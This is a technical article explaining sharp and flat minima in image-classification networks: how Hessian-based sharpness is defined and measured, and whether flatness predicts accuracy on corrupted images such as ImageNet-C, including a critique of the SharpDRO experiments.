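# Sharp and flat minima on clean and corrupted images, and generalisation to shifted test data

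## Loss surfaces, sharp and flat minima, and corrupted images

A neural network that classifies images has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that give a low error on a set of example images, and many different settings do about equally well. These settings are called sharp minima if a small change in the weights raises the error steeply, and flat minima if the weights can change more before the error changes much. The idea that flat minima are better goes back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) linked the poorer test results of networks trained on many images per step to the sharpness of the minima they reach.

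Those test results came from images of the same kind as the training images. It is harder to say whether a network trained mostly or entirely on clean images also performs better at a flat minimum when tested on photographs with sensor noise, fog, motion blur or heavy compression. The answer depends on the definition of "flat" and on the images used to measure flatness.

### The loss surface and its curvature

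The vector w lists all the network's weights. For one image with a known label, the loss is a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. In classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. L(w) is the average loss over a data set, and the loss surface is L as a function of the weights. With two weights, the surface could be drawn as a landscape over a plane, but real networks have millions of weights, so the landscape is only an aid to intuition.

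A loss surface depends on the data used to compute it. Replacing clean images with noisy ones changes the loss at each setting of the weights, even though each setting still defines the same network. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) distinguish the training loss from the population loss, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution that the training images come from. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), lowers the training loss and relies on the population loss falling with it. Test images from another distribution have their own loss surface, and training may not have lowered the loss on it.

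The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of L, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length is the slope in that direction. A minimum is a point with no lower point close by, and the gradient there is zero. Training runs generally stop near a minimum, not exactly at it. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, with a row and a column for every weight, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights change.

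A Hessian has a set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and the curvature along each is its eigenvalue. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and the whole set is the Hessian spectrum. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) treats these eigenvalues as the basic description of local curvature, and the flat-versus-sharp debate as one area where researchers had relied on cruder substitutes. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that the spectrum usually has most eigenvalues crowded near zero and a few large outliers. Most directions in weight space are therefore almost level and a handful are steep. The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has 100 trillion entries, so researchers estimate parts of the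 spectrum without writing out the matrix.

### Two measures of sharpness

Shift the weights by a small vector e, and the loss changes by L(w + e) − L(w). Worst-case sharpness is the largest such change over all shifts of length at most rho:

worst-case sharpness = max of L(w + e) − L(w), over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ rho

The experimenter chooses the perturbation radius rho. Foret and colleagues start from worst-case sharpness in deriving sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains on the loss at nearby weights chosen to make that loss high. Average sharpness uses random weight shifts instead of searching for the worst one. It is the mean change in loss when each component of the shift e is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation rho.

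For small rho both measures reduce to simple formulas. A Taylor expansion gives

L(w + e) − L(w) ≈ g·e + ½ eᵀHe

where g is the gradient. At a minimum g is zero and only the curvature term remains. Now split e into components a₁, a₂ and so on along the eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The curvature term becomes ½(λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …). The squared components can add up to at most rho², and the way to make the sum largest is to spend all of that on the steepest direction. So:

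worst-case sharpness ≈ (rho²/2) × largest eigenvalue

With random Gaussian shifts, each squared component averages rho² regardless of direction, and every eigenvalue contributes:

average sharpness ≈ (rho²/2) × trace

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding formulas for adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's shift to that weight's size. This adjustment matters because one can often rescale a network's layers in a way that changes the plain measures but not the network's outputs.

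A network with two weights and the loss ½(100w₁² + w₂²) has its minimum at (0, 0), where the curvatures are 100 and 1. If rho is 0.1, then rho²/2 is 0.005, so a shift of length rho from the minimum raises the loss by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 along the first weight but by only 0.005 along the second. In a round bowl with curvatures 1 and 1, a shift of that length from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 in every direction.

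| Curvatures at the minimum | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Worst-case sharpness | Average sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 100 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The average can exceed the worst case because the Gaussian shifts are not confined to the radius rho. With two weights, their squared length averages 2 × rho², twice what the worst-case measure allows, and with ten million weights a typical Gaussian shift is more than 3,000 times as long as rho. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, average over random shifts of length exactly rho, which gives rho² × trace / (2D) for D weights. Under that definition, the average sharpness is about 0.25 for the first bowl and 0.005 for the second, and the average cannot exceed the maximum. Readers therefore need the definition of rho to interpret its value.

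The worst-case and average measures can also rank two networks differently. Suppose one network has curvature 100 in a single direction and zero in all others, while a second has curvature 1 in 1,000 directions. At rho = 0.1, the worst-case figures are 0.5 for the first network and 0.005 for the second, so the first is much sharper. The average figures are 0.5 and 5, which make the second sharper. This could happen in real networks, because their spectra have a few outliers and a vast number of small eigenvalues. The worst-case measure depends only on the largest eigenvalue, while the average measure depends on the trace, which also includes the small ones.

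Both formulas assume the weights are at a minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that away from a minimum, the slope term cancels out of the average measure, because a random shift is as likely to go downhill as uphill, but dominates the worst-case measure when rho is small. At a point 0.1 from the bottom of the round bowl, the slope is 0.1, and the worst shift of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.015. This is three times the increase at the bottom, although the curvature is the same everywhere in the bowl. High worst-case sharpness can therefore result from strong curvature or just from the weights being on a slope.

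### The common-corruptions benchmark

Most work on corrupted images uses a test that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
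- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, for 75 corruptions in all. The resulting dataset is ImageNet-C. A smaller version, CIFAR-10-C, uses tiny images in ten classes. Later work often counts the clean images as severity 0.

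The severity scale ranks damage only within one type of corruption, so level 3 fog need not be as hard as level 3 brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich account for this when they score a network. For each corruption type, they add up the network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network. They then average the 15 ratios. A second score subtracts each network's error on clean images before taking the ratios, so it measures how much the network loses under corruption rather than how well it does overall. A network can improve on one score without improving on the other. ResNet-50, a later and much better network, has a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its overall corruption score is 76.7% of AlexNet's. Its second score is 105% of AlexNet's, which is slightly worse. A claim that flat minima "do better" under corruption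 could refer to either score.

Sharpness also differs from the benchmark score because it measures a change in loss rather than the number of wrong answers. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, but the network's answer stays the same.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train networks on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and to state it clearly if they did, because such training makes the test overstate how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen. They supplied four extra corruption types, one per category, for tuning. The training rule was easy to follow when networks learned from curated photographs, but it is much harder now. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a huge web-scraped collection, and they argue that most of these corruptions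 are no longer a shift for a model trained on such data. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION, while their replacement benchmark, which uses six highly artificial distortions, is about 70 away. A web-trained model's good scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect robustness or familiarity with similar images, which cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

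### Training data, measuring data and testing data

Any experiment on sharpness and corruption involves three separate choices of data, and conflating them causes much confusion. The training data determine the network's final weights, the data used to compute sharpness determine which loss surface is examined, and the test data determine the accuracy score. Each can be clean or corrupted, and most combinations make sense as experiments, though they answer different questions.

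A network trained on clean images has one sharpness on those images and another on the same images with noise added, even though its weights are the same. Weights that are close to a minimum of the clean surface generally won't be at a minimum of the noisy one, so some of the difference in worst-case sharpness may come from the slope of the noisy surface. Training a second network on noisy images and measuring its sharpness on them is a different comparison, because both the weights and the surface have changed.

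Andriushchenko and colleagues fix the first two choices. They compare only networks with the same architecture and training set, and they compute sharpness on the same training points, without any random alterations (augmentations) used in training. They reason that changing the architecture or the measuring points changes the loss surface, and that comparing sharpness across different surfaces has no clear geometric meaning. Only the test data shift, so their experiments examine whether sharpness on ordinary training images, which anyone can compute in advance, predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

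Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*, made nearly the opposite choices. They put corrupted images into the training set, in proportions that fall steeply with severity. About 37% of the images are clean and another 37% are at severity 1, but only 0.3% are at severity 5. They then report sharpness and test accuracy separately for each severity. The network therefore trains on every kind of damage in the test set, though rarely on the most severe. Only the frequency of each severity changes between training and test, and Huang and colleagues distinguish this problem from the usual one of moving to a new domain. Their results can show whether flatness on rare, badly damaged images helps with more images like them, which is a separate question from whether flatness on clean images helps with wholly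 new kinds of damage.

### Three views on sharpness and transfer

One view is that flat minima transfer better to shifted data. Huang and colleagues built a training method on this view, and *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses it to explain why some kinds of data augmentation protect against corruption. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that sharpness does not predict transfer. In their experiments, sharpness correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on shifted data. A third view is that sharpness is a by-product of other things. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that it reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and report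 that regularised networks are often both sharper and more robust. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found small networks whose flattest solutions generalise badly. In some of those cases, training for flatness still led to good generalisation, so something besides flatness must have been helping.

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the view that flatness helps generalisation. The strong version is that sharpness and error are positively correlated across networks, closely enough to suggest a causal link. The weak version is that the flattest networks generalise well, while sharp ones may or may not. A sharp network that does well on corrupted images is evidence against only the strong version, whereas a very flat network that does badly is evidence against both.

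## How sharpness and the Hessian spectrum are measured

### Curvature without the full matrix

The usual methods for measuring curvature never form the Hessian and only need its product with a vector. Let v be a direction in weight space, with one number per weight. The product Hv describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along v. As Yao, Gholami and colleagues show in *PyHessian* (2019), software can obtain it by computing the gradient g, taking the single number g·v, and differentiating that number with respect to the weights. Since v does not depend on the weights,

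∇(g·v) = Hv

For the steep bowl of the previous section, ½(100w₁² + w₂²), the gradient g is (100w₁, w₂). With v = (1, 1), g·v is 100w₁ + w₂, and its derivatives are 100 and 1, the entries of Hv. The extra differentiation takes about as much computation as one more gradient. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports about five seconds per Hessian-vector product on an Apple processor, for a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and a batch of 128 images.

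Power iteration uses these products to find the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute size. It starts from a random v, replaces v with Hv scaled back to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the most sharply curved direction soon dominates. In the steep bowl, starting from (1, 1), the first component is 100 times the second after one step and 10,000 times after two. The number vᵀHv then gives the eigenvalue, which can be negative away from a minimum, so its sign needs reporting too. To get the next eigenvalue, one removes the direction already found and starts again. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, computed the top 20 eigenvalues this way, iterating until the relative error of each was one part in 10,000.

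The trace can be estimated without iteration by averaging vᵀHv over many vectors v whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random. The diagonal entries of H contribute fully to each vᵀHv, while the other entries contribute with random signs that cancel on average.

### The whole spectrum, and a cheaper substitute

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the density of the spectrum, meaning the share of eigenvalues near each value. It works as follows:

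1. Draw a random vector and multiply it by H repeatedly, m times in all, keeping at each step only the part perpendicular to the earlier vectors.
2. Write down how H acts within those m directions. The result is a small m-by-m matrix, whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors a computer finds almost instantly.
3. Put a narrow Gaussian bump at each of these m eigenvalues. The bump's weight is the square of the first entry of the matching eigenvector.
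4. Repeat from other random vectors and average the curves.

A few dozen weighted points can approximate a spectrum of millions of eigenvalues because their positions and weights are chosen so that, for any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1, m points give the same total as the full spectrum does for that starting vector. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* used m = 90 and 10 random vectors. On a network with only 15,910 parameters, for which the exact spectrum was available, the area between the estimated and exact density curves was about 0.0012, compared with a total area of 1 under each curve. But these settings require 900 Hessian-vector products over the entire data set, and for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the computation for a single random vector took about half as long as training the network.

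Park and Kim (2021), in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, considered this too expensive for many practical networks. They split the training set into mini-batches of 128 images, the small groups that training handles one at a time, and ran power iteration on the Hessian of each. They then pooled the largest eigenvalues into a histogram. They argued that training itself follows mini-batch gradients and that large eigenvalues influence it most. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) used batches of 16 from a tenth of the training set, took the top five eigenvalues of each, and summarised the histogram by the share of negative eigenvalues and the mean of the positive ones. Both measures would be useful on corrupted images, where trained weights are less likely to be at a minimum.

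This histogram does not approximate the Hessian spectrum of the full data set. Suppose one batch has curvature 100 along the first weight and 0 along the second, and another batch has the reverse. Each has a top eigenvalue of 100, but both eigenvalues of their average Hessian are 50. The top eigenvalue of an average is never larger than the average of the top eigenvalues, and smaller batches usually widen the gap. A corruption that made images differ more in which directions are steep could therefore shift the histogram upwards without changing the full-data top eigenvalue.

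### Searching for the worst weight change

Worst-case sharpness requires a search over weight shifts. The cheapest search treats the loss as a straight slope and takes one step. The best step depends on how the experimenter limits the shift e. An ℓ2 limit holds the length of e to rho, and an ℓ∞ limit lets every weight move by up to rho independently:

- Under the ℓ2 limit, e = rho × g/‖g‖, and the loss rises by about rho times the length of g.
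- Under the ℓ∞ limit, e = rho × sign(g), and the loss rises by about rho times the sum of the absolute entries of g.

With g = (3, 4) and rho = 0.1, the ℓ2 step is (0.06, 0.08) and the rise is 0.5, while the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, 0.1) and the rise is 0.7. The difference grows with the number of weights. For ten million weights, an ℓ∞ step with rho = 0.002 has an ℓ2 length of 6.3, so a value of rho is hard to interpret without knowing which norm limits the step.

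A single step along the gradient can miss the curvature. In the steep bowl at the point (0, 0.1), the gradient points along the second weight, where the loss curves gently. A step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 0.015, while the worst shift of the same length, almost straight along the first weight, raises it by 0.5. Repeating the step from that exact point wouldn't help, because the gradient has no component along the first weight, but starting from a random nearby point would.

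Andriushchenko and colleagues start from a random point and take repeated steps using Auto-PGD, an algorithm that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 to find small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. When the algorithm is applied to weights, each iteration moves uphill, pulls the result back inside the allowed region if it has left, and adds some of the previous move as momentum. The algorithm keeps the best point so far. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to that point, so experimenters don't have to tune the step size for every network. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran 20 iterations, and on CIFAR-10 they saw no visible change with 50, 100 or 200.

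Any such search gives a lower bound, since it may miss a worse shift. The bound may fall short by different amounts on clean and corrupted images, so checking it with more iterations on clean images does not show how close it is on corrupted ones.

### Slope on the corrupted surface

Weights trained on clean images usually have a nonzero gradient on the corrupted loss surface, and that gradient can affect worst-case sharpness more than the curvature does. Suppose the top eigenvalue is 10 on both clean and noisy images, and the gradient has length 2 on noisy images and zero on clean ones. With an ℓ2 limit of rho = 0.05, the gradient contributes 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to sharpness on noisy images, and the curvature contributes at most ½ × 10 × 0.05² = 0.0125. Sharpness on clean images is 0.0125, so the noisy figure is eight or nine times the clean one, although the largest curvature is the same on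 both surfaces.

A smaller rho makes this worse, because the slope term shrinks in proportion to rho and the curvature term in proportion to rho². In this example the two terms are equal only at rho = 0.4, where the approximation behind both formulas may no longer hold. To limit the problem on clean data, Andriushchenko and colleagues restricted their CIFAR-10 comparison to networks with at most 1% training error. That filter does not help when sharpness is measured on noisy images for a network trained on clean ones, because the slope is then part of the noise's effect.

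The simplest remedy is to report the gradient's length alongside the eigenvalues. Another is to measure the loss at w + e and w − e and average the two changes from the loss at w. Averaging cancels the slope and leaves the curvature along e.

The slope still matters in practice, since a network on a steep part of the noisy surface is sensitive to weight changes. But a steep slope means that the noise has moved the minimum away from the network's weights, while the claim that corruption makes minima sharper is about how tightly the surface curves at those weights.

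### Rescaling the layers

In 2017 Dinh and colleagues objected that a network's sharpness can change while its outputs stay the same. Take a network with one input x and output w₁w₂x, trained so that x = 1 gives output 1, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum with zero loss. The Hessian at such a point has the rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), and its eigenvalues are w₁² + w₂² and 0. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, but their top eigenvalues are 2 and 100.01, so the second minimum is about 50 times as sharp.

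Larger networks can be rescaled in the same way. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, one can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. Yao and colleagues replied that this problem does not arise when the model stays the same and only the training settings vary. That addresses deliberate rescaling, but different training settings could still lead to differently balanced layers.

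Rescaling the weights can also change which of two data sets gives the sharper loss surface, even when both are measured on the same network. Suppose clean images give curvature 10 in the first layer and 1 in the second, and noisy images give 1 and 5. Ignoring interactions between the layers, the top eigenvalue is 10 for clean images and 5 for noisy ones, so the clean surface is sharper. Multiplying the first layer's weights by √10 and dividing the second layer's by √10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it divides the first layer's curvature by 10 and multiplies the second's by 10. The clean curvatures become 1 and 10 and the noisy ones 0.1 and 50, so the noisy surface is now sharper.

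Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits each weight's shift relative to the weight's size. Under an ℓ∞ limit with rho = 0.002, no weight may change by more than 0.2% of its own value. In the two-weight example, this multiplies each Hessian entry by the sizes of the two weights it refers to:

| Weights | Plain Hessian (rows) | Top eigenvalue | Rescaled Hessian (rows) | Top eigenvalue |
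|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | (0.01, 1), (1, 100) | 100.01 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. If rescaling multiplies a weight by c, it also multiplies the allowed shift by c, so every shifted version of the original network has a counterpart in the rescaled network with the same loss. They show that this covers the usual rescalings in ResNets and, very nearly, in vision transformers.

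For a model with many such products, β₁, β₂ and so on, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that average adaptive sharpness depends on the sum of the β², while worst-case adaptive sharpness depends on the largest β². Scaling the shifts differently makes the average depend on the sum of the absolute values |β| instead. All three measures are unaffected by rescaling, but they can rank models differently.

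*Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2026) divides a single layer's eigenvalues by their total and measures how uneven the resulting shares are. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so the shares do not change. In one version of the measure, the score is the logarithm of the sum of the squared shares. Eigenvalues of 100 and 1 score −0.02, which counts as sharp, while eigenvalues of 1 and 1 score −0.69, as do eigenvalues of 100 and 100. The measure would therefore show no change if noise multiplied all of a layer's eigenvalues by 100, which makes it a poor choice on its own for testing whether corruption raises sharpness. It also assumes a minimum, and Zhang and colleagues replace stray negative eigenvalues with their absolute values because these are usually tiny, but they may not be tiny on corrupted images.

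### Confident outputs look flat

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the logits, the final scores that the network converts into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit exceeds the wrong one by 2, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 5 raises the difference to 10 and the probability to 0.99995 without changing the network's answers. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this difference is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, so it falls from 0.105 to 0.000045. Adaptive sharpness also allows weight shifts five times as large after the rescaling, which offsets this fall by a factor of 25, but in a linear model the measure still drops by a factor of about 90.

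Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020 that divides each image's logits by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. Multiplying the last layer by any positive number then does not change the loss. For 56 vision transformers that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested on ImageNet, this normalisation changed the rank correlation between average adaptive sharpness and test error from −0.55 to 0.46 at one radius.

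Logit normalisation has its own drawback. With ten classes, it limits the probability of the correct class to about 0.76, so the measured loss differs from the one that training reduced. Trained weights will generally not be at a minimum of the measured loss, and the slope problem can return even on clean training images.

Confidence matters especially for corrupted images because noise tends to reduce it. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.999 to 0.9, p(1 − p) rises from 0.001 to 0.09, even though the prediction is still correct. Some of the extra sharpness on noisy images may therefore be due only to lower confidence.

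Clean images can show a similar effect. Yao and colleagues trained a small network to 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. With those weights, the top eigenvalue was 0.64 on the training images and 32.78 on the test images, where accuracy was 77.68%. Neither set was corrupted. Lower confidence on the test images probably explains part of this 51-fold gap. A gap between clean training images and corrupted test images therefore can't be attributed entirely to corruption.

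### Regularisation, augmentation and batch size

Most training adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. A penalty of ½ × 0.0005 × ‖w‖², which corresponds to the weight decay in Park and Kim's image classifiers, raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by 0.0005. This barely changes a top eigenvalue of 10, but it adds 5,000 to the trace in a network with ten million weights. If the penalty is left out of the measurement, the gradient isn't zero at the trained weights, because at a minimum of the penalised loss the gradient of the unpenalised loss cancels that of the penalty. For a weight vector of length 100, the unpenalised gradient has length 0.05.

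Park and Kim argue that sharpness measurements must include the penalty and the random crops, flips and other augmentations used in training, and that measuring on clean images without them gives incorrect results. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave augmentation out. They compared measurements with and without it on CIFAR-10 and found nearly the same trend at small radii but larger differences at large ones. Park and Kim's choice suits studying how training proceeds, because it uses the loss that training reduces. It is less suitable for comparing clean and corrupted images, because augmentation that includes blur or contrast changes adds some corruption to the "clean" measurement.

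The batch size used for measurement can also affect the result, because searching for a separate worst shift in the weights on each batch can find a larger average rise in loss than searching for one shift that is bad for all images. In practice the effect may be small. Andriushchenko and colleagues found only slight changes when they varied the batch from 16 to 128 images. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales their internal signals using the mean and variance, need more care. If the software recomputes these statistics from each noisy batch, it evaluates a different function from the one that uses statistics stored during clean training.

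Training batch size has a much larger effect. When Yao and colleagues raised it from 16 to 2,048, the top eigenvalue on the training images rose from 0.64 to 80.18, while test accuracy fell only from 77.68% to 77.31%. If a clean-trained and a noise-trained network also differ in batch size, that difference alone could produce a large gap in sharpness.

### A protocol for clean and corrupted images

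The following steps separate these effects as far as current methods allow.

1. Choose images that the network never trained on, and make the corrupted versions from those same images. Keep the labels, the grouping into batches and the random noise fixed across all measurements.
2. Keep the weights and the stored batch-normalisation statistics fixed, and switch off augmentation. Compute the plain loss, and give the effect of any weight penalty separately.
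3. At each severity, report the loss, the error rate, the average confidence and the length of the gradient before any sharpness figure.
4. Report the top eigenvalues with their signs, and the trace. Add worst-case sharpness at several radii, stating the type of limit, and repeat the search with more than 20 iterations at the highest severity.
5. Give adaptive sharpness with and without logit normalisation. If noise raises sharpness only without normalisation, reduced confidence is a likely explanation.
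6. To compare a clean-trained network with a noise-trained one, use the same architecture and training settings, with several random seeds for each. Architecture alone can mislead: when Yao and colleagues removed batch normalisation from a 20-layer ResNet, the top eigenvalue fell from about 150 to 100, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.3%.
7. Measure both networks on both sets of images. Differences between the image sets at fixed weights come from the data, and differences between the networks on the same images come from what each one learned.

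## Sharpness measured at rising levels of corruption

The main evidence for the claim that heavier corruption makes the loss surface sharper is one set of measurements by Huang and colleagues. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-2, a convolutional network with about 1.5 million weights, for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and repeated each experiment three times. They reasoned that a camera sensor collects random hits of noise and that more hits do more damage, so they drew the severities from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The share of images at severity s is then proportional to 1/s!, which makes clean images about 120 times as common as images at severity 5.

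| Severity | Share of training images | Images out of 50,000 | Images per class in CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.367 | 18,350 | 1,835 |
| 1 | 0.367 | 18,350 | 1,835 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 9,200 | 920 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 3,050 | 305 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 750 | 75 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 150 | 15 |

The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that the experiment used the full CIFAR-10 training set. If it used CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes, there would be one or two images per class at severity 5.

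### What the curves show

Huang and colleagues plotted the loss surface at each corruption severity for two training methods. The surface became sharper as severity rose under GroupDRO, which trains on whichever severity currently has the highest loss. It stayed flat under their own method, SharpDRO, which also penalises sharpness at that severity. They report that sharpness measured during training also rose gradually with severity, and that SharpDRO kept it much lower than other methods did, especially on severely corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 validation images with Gaussian noise, SharpDRO had the shortest gradients, and their length was almost the same at every severity.

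These curves support an ordering, but the text gives no numerical values for them. Readers can't tell from the text whether sharpness at severity 5 was two or fifty times the clean value.

The sharpness and gradient curves are also not independent evidence. Huang and colleagues compute sharpness by taking a single step based on the gradient, so a large gradient at severity 5 would produce high sharpness even if the loss surface curved no more than the surface for clean images. The same caution applies to their measurement of how far the network's confidence in its top class fell when they shifted the weights by this step. At epoch 30, the fall tended to be larger for more severely corrupted images, though the results for different severities overlapped.

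### The size of the weight change

The size of the weight change used to compute the sharpness curves is unclear. The paper's definition limits the change to an ℓ2 length of rho, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.05. Under that limit the step should be rho × g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient, but they give rho × sign(g), the step for an ℓ∞ limit. With 1.5 million weights, that step has an ℓ2 length of about 61, or about 1,200 times the stated limit. It would move every weight by 0.05, whereas weights in the network's widest layers typically start training with a standard deviation of only about 0.04. Such a change would probably destroy the network's accuracy, so the plotted values are unlikely to come from it. The update rule in the appendix uses a third step, rho × g, which is not divided by the gradient's length.

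Omitting the division by the gradient norm changes the comparison between severities as well as the overall scale. Suppose rho is 0.05 and the gradient has length 0.5 on clean images and 2 at severity 5. The normalised step raises the loss by about rho × ‖g‖, which gives 0.025 and 0.1, a ratio of 4. Without the division, the increase is about rho × ‖g‖², which gives 0.0125 and 0.2, a ratio of 16. Part of a steep rise in measured sharpness with severity could therefore come from the missing division.

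The formula as written also uses a separate worst shift for each image and then averages the results. Two images with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would each have a sharpness of about rho, even though the gradients cancel in their average loss. Code for this kind of training normally uses one shift per batch, and the paper does not specify which version the curves show.

### Severity and scarcity rise together

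Severity 5 has the most damaged images and the fewest of them, about 150. From severity 1 upwards, the number of images falls at every level as the damage increases, so the measurements can't show which of the two makes the loss surface sharper. Huang and colleagues blame severe corruption, but they also argue that scarce noisy images lie far apart in a high-dimensional space, so training explores too little of the space around each one and leaves a sharp loss surface.

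The loss on a group of images can have a steep slope just because the group is rare. At a minimum of the ordinary training loss, the gradients of the six severities, each multiplied by its share of the images, add up to zero (ignoring any weight penalty). Severity 5 has a share of 0.003, so it can have a gradient of length 1 while the remaining images need an average gradient of only about 0.003 to balance it. If all six severities were equally common, the other five would need an average gradient of 0.2. Ordinary training therefore does very little to reduce the slope for a rare group. GroupDRO gives the rare group more weight, but the model can then fit its 150 images closely without learning much about new ones.

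A small group can also look sharper simply because fewer images go into the measurement. Suppose the images' gradients average zero over the whole distribution, but their typical length is 10. The average over n images has a typical length of 10/√n, which is 0.82 for 150 images and 0.07 for 18,350. If Huang and colleagues computed sharpness on the training images themselves, this effect alone could make severity 5 look about 11 times as steep as severity 0. Measuring sharpness on equal numbers of held-out images at each severity would remove the effect.

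Severities 0 and 1 have the same share of the training set, so a gap between their curves cannot come from different numbers of images. This is the least confounded comparison in the experiment, but it also involves the least damage. A reversed mixture, with 150 clean images and 18,350 at severity 5, would be a stronger test. If damage causes sharpness, severity 5 should still have the sharpest surface. If having few training images causes it, the clean images should. Training on equal numbers at every severity, then repeating the experiment with all the numbers cut by the same factor, would show the size of each effect.

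### Noise and blur in a linear model

Whether corruption should increase curvature at all is easiest to see in a linear model, where the Hessian has an exact formula. The model's output is w·x, where x lists the image's pixel values, and the squared loss is ½(w·x − y)². Differentiating twice with respect to w removes the target y and the weights, and leaves the average of xxᵀ over the images, called the second-moment matrix of the inputs:

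H = E[xxᵀ]

Now add independent noise n to every pixel, with mean zero and variance s². The cross terms average to zero, so

E[(x + n)(x + n)ᵀ] = E[xxᵀ] + s²I

where I is the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue rises by exactly s². A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs, so noise with s = 0.1 adds 0.01 to each eigenvalue and 30.72 to the trace.

In this model, noise raises average sharpness but barely changes worst-case sharpness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the clean trace is 960, and the curvature along the direction in which all the weights change equally is at least 768. Noise raises the trace by about 3% and the top eigenvalue by about a thousandth of one per cent. The relative effect is largest in the flattest directions, where an eigenvalue of 0.0001 becomes 0.0101. The derivation is slightly idealised,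 because pixel values in real noisy images are clipped at black and white.

Other kinds of corruption change the matrix differently. The table below shows this for two neighbouring pixels with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The first eigenvalue corresponds to the brightness they share and the second to the difference between them.

| Damage | Eigenvalue for shared brightness | Eigenvalue for the difference | Trace |
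|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Independent noise with variance 0.25 | 2.15 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| Blur that replaces both pixels with their average | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Contrast cut by half | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Brightness raised by 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

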